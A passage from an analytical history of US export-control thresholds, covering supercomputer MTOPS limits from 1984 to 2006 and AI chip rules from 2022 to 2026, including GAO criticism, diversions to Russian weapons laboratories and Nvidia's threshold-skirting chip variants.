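It found no empirical evidence for the conclusion that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The authors had listed relevant features but given only vague values for them, such as a range of 200 to several thousand machines. They had not estimated the cost of tracking the computers.

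GAO also found that the study lacked a required assessment of how countries of concern could use the computers for military purposes. It described American uses in detail but gave only a general indication of what other countries could do. Seymour Goodman, its principal author, told GAO that the government did not collect enough data for such an assessment. GAO accepted that only the government could have supplied the data, but pointed out that officials had relaxed the controls without doing the assessment themselves.

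The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), the record of a September 1998 hearing, contains GAO's account of the authors' reply to the charge of missing evidence. They considered their information sufficient for their theoretical approach, though they did not have figures for the number of computers in use at each performance level. They were less sure about their definition of "uncontrollable", and, according to a GAO witness, they admitted that machines in the 4,000 to 5,000 range did not fully meet it.

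William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, defended the study more forcefully. He said companies had given its authors further data in confidence. He argued that the best evidence was sales since its publication. By 1998, manufacturers had sold thousands of computers rated at 1,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and a few thousand rated at 5,000 to 10,000.

These sales figures are reasonably good support for the forecast that computers of about 7,500 MTOPS would be uncontrollable by 1997, since a few thousand machines is within the range where companies said tracking became difficult. But Reinsch was defending his own department's policy, and the number of machines sold does not show how easily a Chinese weapons laboratory could get one. He told the senators that the United States could not realistically keep such organizations from secretly obtaining computers "much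 below 10,000 MTOPS". At constant growth from the 1995 estimate, the lower bound would have been about 13,600 MTOPS by then, so the forecast may have risen somewhat too fast.

At least one leak was proven. In July 1998, an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and was fined $8.5 million, in a case that Reinsch linked to computers found in Russian weapons laboratories. The evidence is mixed because the Russians did get the computers, but from a company that broke the rules, and the American authorities found out.

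### How much control is worth paying for

In the Stanford framework, a computer is controllable if government and industry can regulate it with a tolerable amount of time, effort and money, so calling one "uncontrollable" is partly a judgment about how much is too much. Cochran asked whether a computer could therefore become uncontrollable simply because nobody wanted to pay to control it. Harold Johnson, who presented GAO's findings, agreed that the definition could be read that way.

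Goodman and colleagues wrote that the tolerable cost depends partly on the risk from an unwanted export. A government might reasonably spend a lot to stop a sale that would improve an enemy's nuclear missiles, but very little to stop one that would improve its weather forecasts. So officials can't fully judge whether a computer is controllable without some idea of how the buyer would use it. The missing assessment of foreign military uses therefore weakened the lower bound as well as the upper one.

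Johnson wanted the government to assess the security risk first. Reinsch acknowledged that the administration had instead started by asking what it could control. He thought it was pointless to study the harm from exports that nobody could stop.

His answer is convincing for personal computers, which manufacturers sold by the million, but less so for machines of 7,000 MTOPS. Only a few thousand of those existed, so a government that knew the danger was serious could have chosen to spend more on tracking them.

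### Foreign availability and controllability

American law already had a different test, called foreign availability. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, an item meets this test if restricted countries can get it from outside the United States without restriction. The foreign supply must be large enough, and close enough in quality to the American product, to make the control ineffective.

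GAO applied this test in 1998 and concluded that computers above 2,000 MTOPS did not meet it. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad. Japan and Germany, where the main foreign competitors were based, had export controls similar to the American ones. China's own computers were believed to start at about 2,500 MTOPS and India's to reach about 2,000, but both countries made them in small quantities and at lower quality. American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in the group of countries that included China, India and Russia.

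None of this contradicted the Stanford study, whose lower bound was based on American machines. Reinsch told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that GAO had probably found the right answer to the wrong question. A weapons program needs perhaps four, five or ten computers, which it can buy secondhand, rather than a domestic industry that can compete with IBM. Reinsch's staff had searched the internet and found sellers in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel, and many of their machines exceeded 2,000 MTOPS. Foreign officials had told GAO that they did not enforce American rules on reselling computers that had left the United States without a license.

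The two tests can therefore produce different results for the same computer, and the remedies differ too. If a Chinese company made an equally good machine, American controls would fail whatever Washington did. But if the only source was an American machine resold in Austria, Washington could still require licenses for sales to Austria. Reinsch conceded that the United States could control more computers if it restricted sales to everyone, including its closest allies.

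He thought controls would do too much harm. American computer companies earned about half their revenue abroad, and they spent part of it on research that also benefited the Pentagon. Military orders were less than a tenth of their business, too little to keep them going. If controls shut them out of foreign markets, he expected companies in South Korea, Taiwan and Europe to start making high-end machines within 9 to 12 months. Export controls would then have created the foreign availability that GAO had not found. He offered no evidence for this estimate, and it looks too short given how far behind GAO said other countries were.

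Controllability is a better test than foreign availability of whether a threshold will work, because a buyer can use a smuggled or secondhand computer instead of a new one. But foreign availability is easier to verify, since auditors can check who makes a product and where they sell it. Using it as the test also makes it harder for companies to argue that a control is hopeless when it is only inconvenient.

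### Nuclear weapons as a test case

The Stanford group's follow-up report of April 1998, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that controls were still viable "although much weaker than in the past". Plenty of military work still used powerful computers, but it had become increasingly difficult to find work that was extremely important, that a country of concern would probably do well, and that would suffer severely without computers whose export governments could control.

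The case for a threshold to limit nuclear weapons design was strong, but it weakened in this way. Basic designs had never needed a powerful computer, and by 1995 a workstation of about 1,400 MTOPS could run what the Energy Department called "fairly robust" simulations.

In June 1998 the Energy Department completed a study of how much faster computers would help a nuclear weapons program. According to GAO's summary, it found, like the Stanford study, that test data is important, so the benefit depends partly on what test data the buyer has. A country building its first weapon would gain almost nothing, because a personal computer is enough for the simple designs it could probably make.

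After India and Pakistan tested nuclear devices in May 1998, the Energy Department thought their new data might allow them to make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Selling them the same computers had therefore become more dangerous. But if the Stanford estimates were right, machines of that speed had been uncontrollable since at least 1995, so a threshold could no longer keep the two countries from getting them.

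Russia had so much testing experience that computers would help it less, though they could increase its confidence that its existing weapons still worked. China stood to benefit most, particularly if a treaty banned all nuclear tests and its designers had to rely on simulation. A 1995 Stanford report concluded that replacing tests with simulation required the most powerful computers available, which governments could still control, but that other countries might keep their weapons safe by simpler methods that needed far less computing. The best remaining nuclear argument for a threshold was therefore to keep the fastest machines from China, and that would have justified only a limit far above 1,500 MTOPS.

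## How computer thresholds were raised after 1984

The United States raised its best-known computer threshold nearly a thousandfold between 1991 and 2002, from 195 MTOPS to 190,000. Under the Stanford framework, officials were supposed to weigh what they could control against what an adversary could do with the computers, but they set nearly every new threshold by estimating which machines would soon be on general sale. GAO complained that they had not studied the military consequences. The computer industry and two administrations replied that the old thresholds had become unenforceable regardless of what such a study might find.

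### From named machines to 190,000 MTOPS

Supercomputers became an export control problem in the mid-1970s, when Cray Research began selling them. By the early 1980s Japanese companies could build them too, so the United States needed Japan's cooperation. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, describes their 1984 accord as a set of informal guidelines for sales to any country except the United States, Japan and Canada. CoCom already restricted sales to communist countries, and the accord extended controls to other countries through a list of named machines.

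The list worked as long as supercomputers were huge, rare and dependent on the manufacturer's engineers. In the late 1980s smaller machines began to match their performance, and the US government started defining supercomputers by speed. It set the threshold at 160 megaflops in 1988. Two years later the Commerce Department replaced that definition with three thresholds, 100, 150 and 300 megaflops, for different groups of countries.

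The table gives the main thresholds, mostly from GAO and from McLoughlin and Fergusson. In 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, could buy any computer without a license. Tier 2 included most of Latin America and Southeast Asia. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, could buy almost no computers.

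| Date | Threshold | Who was affected | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | About ten machines listed by name | Buyers outside the US, Japan and Canada | To limit weapons proliferation beyond the Eastern bloc |
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS | Buyers outside the US and Japan | To give both suppliers a common definition |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Buyers outside the US and Japan | New technology and wider uses |
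| January 1996 | 10,000 MTOPS | Tier 2 | Slower machines were, or soon would be, uncontrollable |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS (civilian), 2,000 (military) | Tier 3 | Same |
| July 1999 | 20,000 MTOPS | Tier 2 | Rapid technological change |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS (civilian), 6,500 (military, from January 2000) | Tier 3 | Machines with four and eight processors expected by mid-2000 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 MTOPS | Tier 2 | Faster mass-market processors expected within six months |
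| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS (civilian), 12,500 (military, from August 2000) | Tier 3 | Same |
| August 2000 | 45,000 MTOPS | Tier 2 | Next generation of processors |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all users | Tier 3 | Eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS expected in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS; tier 2 merged into tier 1 | Tier 3 | President Clinton saw no meaningful standard left, but the law required a control |
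| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Tier 3 | Servers with 32 processors expected in early 2002 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT) | Mainly tier 3 | APP replaced MTOPS |

Accounts differ on why the 1994 threshold was 1,500 when the US government had wanted 2,000. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite Japanese protests, while Johnston credits lobbying by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

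The 195 and 190,000 MTOPS thresholds belonged to different rules, so the 974-fold increase between them, almost ten doublings in under 11 years, is not a like-for-like comparison. The 195 MTOPS threshold applied to nearly every country and added safeguards to sales that often needed a license anyway. The 190,000 MTOPS threshold determined whether a buyer in tier 3 needed a license. After 1996, no threshold applied to a German university, and the increases made no difference for Iran. For a military buyer in China, a fairer comparison is the rise from 2,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 190,000 in 2002, a factor of 95.

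The thresholds also rose unevenly. They did not change for three and a half years after January 1996. Then five increases in 30 months raised the civilian threshold for tier 3 from 7,000 to 190,000, doubling it about every six months.

The United States raised its thresholds quickly largely because ordinary computers were passing them. By October 1999 Motorola and AMD were selling single processors rated at 2,469 and 2,130 MTOPS, above the 1996 threshold for military buyers in tier 3. If the 1996 rules had still been in force in 2004, when most new desktops were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, an office in Beijing would have needed an American license for each of the faster ones.

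### How officials picked the numbers

Officials set most of the later thresholds by asking manufacturers what they were about to sell. In 1999 Intel expected that by July 2000 a machine with four of its Pentium III Xeon processors would rate 6,250 MTOPS and one with eight would rate 12,251. The new tier 3 thresholds were just above those ratings, at 6,500 and 12,300. GAO found that officials used the same method in August 2000, when they expected a machine of 26,000 MTOPS and raised the threshold to 28,000.

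This approach kept each threshold just above a product that companies wanted to sell in volume. It also made the thresholds depend on manufacturers' forecasts of their own sales, which were sometimes wrong.

### The diversions of 1997

In 1996 Hewlett-Packard and IBM applied for licenses to sell powerful computers to Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, and the Clinton administration refused. The ministry said it needed the computers to keep its warheads safe and reliable without nuclear tests. In February 1997 the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that the ministry had bought American computers anyway. Silicon Graphics had sold it several without a license, and they were going to Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Mikhailov boasted that they were ten times faster than anything previously available in Russia.

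According to Johnston, press reports rated the computers at about 4,500 MTOPS. GAO calculated that the laboratory could link them into a system rated at 9,000 MTOPS, or perhaps 14,000. The head of Silicon Graphics said the Russians had described the work as environmental science, and admitted "serious judgmental errors". The laboratory's website mentioned its work on nuclear explosives, and a 1995 Commerce Department handbook for exporters had listed it as a weapons design facility.

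Another Russian weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16, obtained 16 IBM computers. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the US government first demanded them back. After two years of talks, Russia agreed to move them to a new commercial computing center that opened in the same city in October 1999.

In the Chinese case, one of Sun Microsystems' Hong Kong distributors allegedly sold a Sun computer without a license in 1997. American officials traced it to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, a weapons research facility run by the Chinese army, and it was back in the United States by November.

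The threshold was low enough to cover the sales in these cases, because a computer of 4,500 MTOPS needed a license if it was going to a nuclear weapons laboratory. But the 1996 rules let the exporter decide whether a tier 3 buyer was civilian, and a civilian buyer needed no license below 7,000 MTOPS. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project told Congress that this was a "dishonor system", because a company earned money by not looking closely. Under the 1994 rules, an official would have reviewed the sales whatever the buyers claimed to be.

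Press reports in June 1997 also said that China had hundreds of American computers above 2,000 MTOPS, some of which it had bought at about 1,900 MTOPS and upgraded. But in 1998, government agencies could not give GAO any evidence of such upgrades.

### The 1998 defense authorization act

Congress responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998, which President Clinton signed in November 1997. His national security adviser had threatened a veto over the computer provisions, but the White House backed down. The act did not change the thresholds but added three procedures for tier 3.

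- Notification: an exporter had to tell the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS. Commerce and four other agencies had ten days to object, and a single objection meant that the exporter had to apply for a license.
- Checks after shipment: Commerce had to verify where each of these computers was and how the buyer was using it, or explain why it had not.
- A waiting period: before raising the 2,000 MTOPS level, the President had to send Congress a report and wait 180 days. The report had to cover the foreign availability of faster computers, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on American security.

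The waiting period added to the revision lag. When Clinton raised the thresholds in July 1999, the new civilian figure took effect immediately, but the notification level stayed at 2,000 until January 2000. Until then, exporters had to notify the government about machines with a single Motorola or AMD processor. A Sun executive had told Congress in 1994 that the company's products lasted only 18 months on average, so the wait could take up a third of a product's life. Officials therefore had another reason to base thresholds on machines that did not exist yet. In October 2000 Congress cut one of the act's notice periods to 60 days, and the increase announced in January 2002 took effect about two months later.

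The checks soon fell behind. In a September 1999 review, GAO found that exporters had shipped 390 computers that required a check in fiscal year 1998, and that Commerce had completed 104 of the checks. All 104 were favorable, but an unfinished check had turned up signs that two computers may have been diverted to a military user. Nearly two-thirds of the unchecked computers had been exported to China, which allowed no visits until 1998 and controlled their schedule afterward. By January 2002 the backlog was about 700, although some of those computers were by then too slow to be worth checking.

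### What the government approved

From November 18, 1997, when the act became law, to August 27, 1999, the United States approved the export of 4,092 computers above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries, according to GAO. China accounted for 1,924, followed by Russia, Israel and Saudi Arabia. The average machine rated 3,568 MTOPS, below the level the Stanford researchers had called uncontrollable in 1995. The fastest, at 28,980 MTOPS, was for Saudi Arabia.

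GAO counted 141 of the computers, or 3.4 percent, as possibly going to sensitive users, because their exporters had needed a license. The count excludes machines above 7,000 MTOPS, which required a license for any buyer in tier 3.

The small share might mean that few buyers were dangerous, or that officials knew little about them, since an agency could object only if it had reason to suspect the buyer. The differences between countries make the second explanation plausible. Licenses covered 79 of the 113 computers sold to India but only 48 of the 1,924 sold to China, and Indian buyers were probably not 28 times as likely as Chinese buyers to have military connections. The Commerce Department raised a different objection, saying GAO's estimate was misleading because a license requirement did not prove that a buyer was sensitive.

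### The criticism of the rises

GAO complained most persistently that the administration never did the security analysis the act required. The President's report of July 1999 acknowledged that computers in the newly released range had important military uses, such as aircraft design and submarine detection. But it discussed how much the American military depended on a healthy computer industry instead of assessing what Russia or China might do with these computers. The August 2000 report covered 22 military applications, although the 1998 Stanford study had identified 172 that ran on computers up to the new threshold.

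GAO also asked what officials meant by "widely available" and "uncontrollable", which no law or regulation defined. The Defense Department said that manufacturers would make millions of machines with four and eight processors, but industry data for 2000 suggested about 550,000 with four and fewer than 200,000 with eight. Customers also still needed the manufacturer's help to add processors to an eight-processor Intel machine, which gave the manufacturer some chance to notice what they were doing. The Commerce Department replied that the terms required judgment.

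The criticism was strongest in 2002. The President's report had named ten companies that would flood the market with 32-processor servers early that year. GAO contacted them and found that only Unisys was making one. A market research firm said that no company had shipped any in the first quarter. Commerce had not formally studied foreign availability because, its officials said, the industry had made its case informally. Defense officials acknowledged that they had based the 190,000 threshold on the market and what they believed they could control, rather than on military applications.

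A House select committee under Representative Christopher Cox was more concerned with enforcement. Congress had created it in 1998 to investigate technology transfers to China, and it published a declassified report in May 1999. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the committee concluded that Chinese buyers had evaded American policy and that officials had failed to monitor them. It also found that private companies in China were hard to tell apart from state ones, so a civilian buyer might be supplying the army. It proposed assessing the threat from computer exports every year, and setting lower thresholds for China if Beijing refused proper inspections.

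The Clinton administration agreed that the computers should go only to commercial users and that it needed to be able to visit them. But it said no country would accept inspections without notice, and that visiting every site, including those of well-known customers, would waste effort.

### The defense of the rises

Officials in both administrations argued that the government had no choice about raising the thresholds and that critics were asking only for a better explanation of the increases. In 2002 the State Department conceded that the President's report had gaps, but said they did not affect the main finding, because a country that could not buy a fast computer could link slower ones. GAO called the increases unjustified, but it had itself concluded in December 2000 that controls on individual machines were ineffective for this reason.

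GAO answered that linked machines were slower for some work and harder to run, so a country would still gain something from being able to buy a fast computer. This is a reasonable argument for a delay, but a weaker one for keeping a threshold indefinitely.

Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the Defense Department's own computing needs. GAO took this as a sign that the new threshold would release machines useful for almost any military purpose. The State Department instead saw it as evidence that computers below the existing threshold could already do nearly all of that work, including weapons design, if somewhat more slowly.

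The increases of 1999 and 2000 are the easiest to defend. Single processors were passing the 2,000 MTOPS level, and the United States did not generally control exports of the parts used to build machines with four or eight processors. The 2002 increase has much less support. In 2001 the Commerce Department received only 16 license applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, a number even a small office could handle. The administration could have waited until the new servers were selling.

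### Evidence of military harm and lost sales

Weapons laboratories in Russia certainly obtained American computers, but there is no public evidence that the computers improved any particular weapon. GAO wrote in 2002 that the true uses and users of many exported computers were unknown because the U.S. government had been unable to monitor them.

The best evidence comes from an April 2001 Energy Department report on what the computers could do. It found that machines with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese designers examining likely gaps in their nuclear program. By then the threshold for China was already 85,000 MTOPS. The two numbers are not quite comparable, because the threshold is based on theoretical peak performance and effective performance is usually well below that. Still, the report suggests that the government had decontrolled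 computers that would help those designers. A Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that year identified a less obvious problem. A country that simulates its weapons needs fewer live tests and less visible manufacturing, so foreign intelligence agencies have less to observe.

The evidence of lost sales is also weak. In 1994 the Council on Competitiveness, which favored freer trade, estimated that American companies lost $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs because of the remaining controls, many of which were removed in 1996. The industry's favorite example was Cray, which applied to sell a supercomputer to India in 1990 and lost the deal in 1993 after India built its own. Supporters of the controls replied that the delay had slowed India's nuclear work. They also pointed out that no foreign rival had taken the sale, since India had to develop its own machine when it could not buy one.

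Later figures suggest that the direct losses were small. Only 6 percent of American high-performance computer exports went to tier 3 between January 1996 and September 1997. The government approved 15 of the 16 applications in 2001, and six of those approvals were for China. In 2004 American companies exported $780 million of computers and components to China, about 3 percent of their worldwide total. License applications for computer equipment, software and technology to China were worth $35 million in fiscal year 2004.

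These figures omit sales that companies never attempted because of the paperwork, and customers who switched suppliers to avoid a delay. Industry representatives also told Defense officials in 2001 that China mattered mainly as a long-term market. But the President's reports contained little evidence of such losses, and their claim that tighter controls would seriously damage the industry was about as poorly documented as the claims of military harm.

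### The end of MTOPS

The 1998 act also made MTOPS hard to replace, because Congress had written the act's requirements in that measure. Clinton recommended in January 2001 that his successor seek repeal, and the Commerce Department told GAO the next year that it could not drop MTOPS without a change in the law. In May 2003 the House rejected repeal by 217 votes to 207.

The State Department raised another objection in 2002, telling GAO that other Wassenaar members would not accept a measure based on adjusted gigaflops (billions of floating-point operations per second). Three years later, however, they accepted APP, much the same kind of measure.

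The first American threshold in the new unit was 0.75 WT, just below the 0.86 WT rating of a BlueGene/L with 1,024 processors. Officials have continued to raise the threshold. It reached 29 WT in 2018, doubling about every 28 months, and is now 70 WT.

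## AI chip thresholds from 2022 to 2026

The APP threshold for computers is a poor guide to AI chips, and in October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a separate threshold for AI chips bound for China. Officials tightened it a year later and added controls on memory in 2024. But in January 2026 they began to consider allowing sales to China of chips with more than three times the processing performance of the chip on which the first rule was based.

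### The October 2022 rule

Under the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security announced on October 7, 2022, an exporter needed a license to send China any chip that met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, adding both directions together.
- Its total processing performance (TPP), as officials later named the measure, was 4,800 or more.

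A chip reached the 4,800 threshold if it could perform 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 600 trillion 8-bit ones. Officials would review most license applications under a presumption of denial. The rule gave nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, military planning and the surveillance of Chinese citizens as reasons for the control, but it did not estimate how much computing power any of these required.

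Both thresholds closely match the specifications of Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI models. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, or 4 percent above the processing threshold. Its links to other chips run at 600 GB/s, exactly the threshold for link speed.

Link speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to keep exchanging intermediate results. A chip with slow links spends part of its time waiting. But a manufacturer could avoid the rule by missing either condition, and it gave up much less by slowing the links than by reducing the chip's arithmetic speed. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with links of 400 GB/s. It later made the same change to the newer H100 to create the H800, which needed no license even though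 its TPP of 15,832 was more than three times the threshold.

Slower links turned out to be a modest handicap. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers arranged the work so that the chips kept computing while data was in transit.

### The October 2023 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security defended imposing its first rule in 2022 without a long delay, arguing that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chips. A year after that rule, it conceded that some uncontrolled chips "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". Nvidia had been able to sell two such chips, the A800 and H800, for about a year, twice as long as the notice period that the Bureau had considered too risky.

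In the revised rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link speed threshold and added one for performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. It also created a middle tier, in which an exporter notifies the bureau and can ship if the bureau does not object within 25 days.

| TPP | Performance density | Data center chips bound for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License, with a presumption of denial |
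| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | License, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notification |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notification |

The density figure again seems to come from the A100, which has an area of 826 square millimeters and a density of about 6.0. If a manufacturer tried to avoid the rule by dividing the A100 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 and the same density of 6.0, so each would still need a license. If the manufacturer divided it into four, each chip would have a TPP of 1,248, and none would need a license. The density test therefore makes this workaround more expensive, because the buyer has more chips to connect and power, but doesn't prevent it.

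Nvidia took a different route with the H20, a full-size processor with reduced arithmetic performance. Its TPP of 2,368 was just below the notification tier's limit of 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 was below the limit of 3.2. The TPP limit was the tighter of the two for a processor of that size, because its density would reach 3.2 only when its TPP passed 2,600.

Nvidia had held the H800's links to 400 GB/s, but once the export rules no longer covered link speed, it gave the H20 the H100's full 900 GB/s. The H20's memory was also faster than the H100's, at 4,000 GB/s compared with 3,350 GB/s.

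Officials expected ordinary products to cross the new thresholds, as desktop computers had in the 1990s. They exempted chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers if their TPP is below 4,800, so that the rule would not cover more and more consumer hardware as it improved. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card on sale since October 2022, was already too fast for the exemption, with a TPP of nearly 5,300. Nvidia released a slower version for the Chinese market, the 4090D, with a TPP just below 4,800.

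### Memory in December 2024

The next change targeted Chinese chipmakers. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Huawei and other Chinese designers depended on foreign suppliers for HBM, mainly in South Korea.

The new rule, in the Federal Register (2024), took effect on December 2, 2024, with a later compliance date for the memory controls. It covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks with a memory bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimeter, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. A stack of HBM3, the type in the H100, moves about 819 GB/s and occupies roughly 120 square millimeters, so its density is nearly 7 GB/s per square millimeter. The threshold covered essentially all the HBM then in production.

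A license exception allows some sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks below 3.3 GB/s per square millimeter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* requires the seller to have its headquarters in the United States or one of a group of friendly countries. The control also covers many stacks made abroad. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that a rule on products made with American technology can bring them under American jurisdiction.

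The control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) does not cover memory already mounted in a finished processor, so the H20 was unaffected. The control was meant to slow foreign availability, the supply of comparable chips from foreign makers. In 2023 a commenter had told the bureau that its controls were helping Chinese suppliers, and the bureau answered that it had meant to restrict "key gateway items" that China could not make. HBM was such an item, and withholding it limited how many competitive AI chips China could produce.

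### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that exporting the H20 to China now required a license. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with the published thresholds, and the administration restricted it by notifying the company directly, without changing those thresholds. According to Nvidia's statement to investors, the requirement also applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The company expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments.

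By August the administration had dropped the ban and agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* (Lewis, 2026), a forum post critical of the sales, reports that the Chinese government then blocked the chip and told companies to buy Huawei's instead. Some experts suspected that Beijing was holding out for a better chip.

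On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 percent share of the revenue. He had also considered allowing sales of a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100 but faster memory, and its TPP is more than six times that of the H20.

### The January 2026 rule

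The rule that carried out this decision took effect on January 15, 2026. A company still needs a license to send China any chip above the 4,800 threshold, but officials now review applications case by case for chips under both the 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s limits.

To qualify, a chip must pass the laboratory test and must already have been on sale in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security set several other conditions:

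- The exporter's shipments of a chip to China, measured in total TPP, cannot exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers since the chip went on sale.
- Chinese orders cannot delay American ones or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- The chips cannot go to military or weapons users, either directly or through remote access. The exporter has to list the intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.
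- A cloud company that rents out the chips cannot pass on the parameters of a model trained on them to an undisclosed user without permission.

The cap is high. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated it at about 900,000 H200-equivalents, according to Lewis. OpenAI's total computing capacity in October 2025 was about 1.1 million. But each chip model has its own cap, so the H200 allowance grows only while Americans keep buying H200s, and most large customers have switched to newer models.

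The laboratory test also lets the government collect its 25 percent as a tariff. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so testing them in the United States means importing them first. Lewis expects a court challenge to this arrangement and doubts that American officials can verify what Chinese buyers promise.

The table compares eight chips with the thresholds, using approximate figures from the manufacturers. Only the A100 and H100 predate the October 2022 rule. The H20, H200, MI325X and B200 came out after the 2023 rule replaced it, so their entries in the 2022 column show how the earlier rule would have applied. Performance density affects the result only for the H20, because every other chip has a TPP above 4,800.

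| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Covered by 2022 rule | Covered by 2023 rule | January 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 | Yes | Yes | Below both |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 | No | Yes | Below both |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes | Below both |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes | Below both |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No | Below both |
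| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes | Below both |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 896 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes | Below both |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | Yes | Yes | Above both |

The A800 and H800 did not change between 2022 and 2026, but they could be sold without a license in 2022, required one under a presumption of denial in 2023, and became eligible for case-by-case review in 2026.

### What reached China

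Few H200s have gone to China. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy them, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had delivered none. In July the department cleared three more buyers of Nvidia and AMD chips, including a unit of the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, notes that Kessler's assessment included Hong Kong.

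China seems to have held back H200 sales more than the American government did. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. But China had introduced its own case-by-case review of imports. In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, although Washington had cleared them for up to 100,000 apiece. Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland to protect domestic chipmakers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

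That left very few places to put the chips. The January rule covers only users in China or Macau, and a Chinese company's data center elsewhere, such as in Malaysia, still faces a presumption of denial. Hong Kong satisfies both governments, because American export rules treat it as part of China while Chinese customs treats it as separate. But Hong Kong does not have enough electricity for the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

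On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) also quotes her as saying that Nvidia's forecasts included no revenue from them. The two reported deliveries total about 2 percent of the CNAS estimate of the cap. A few other companies were expecting similar shipments in August, so the final total may be somewhat higher.

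### Congress

Members of both parties attacked the administration's policy at the July hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the Commerce Department had not added a Chinese company to its list of restricted buyers since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. He said Trump had turned export controls into a bargaining chip. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, was angrier about Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies may have obtained through foreign subsidiaries. He thought guidance issued in May let them keep the chips. Kessler replied that companies without a license should report themselves, which Huizenga called "unacceptable".

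Congress had not reversed the January rule by early December 2026. Its leaders were preparing to attach three chip bills to the defense bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, as introduced would let Congress review and block individual chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales. Press coverage describes the package as a ban on sales of Blackwell chips. If the final text goes no further than that, it will put into law roughly the same limit that the administration set in January, which allows H200 sales.

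A November rule lets the Commerce Secretary decide which buyers need more safeguards, according to Wang (2026) in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*.

### Why officials relaxed the controls

The January rule closely resembles the computer rules of 1999 to 2002. In those years, officials set thresholds just above the performance of machines that companies wanted to sell. The January rule's limit of 21,000 TPP is less than 1 percent above the TPP of AMD's MI325X. Officials published no estimate in either period of how the newly available hardware would help the Chinese military. The causes may still have been different, and three should be considered separately.

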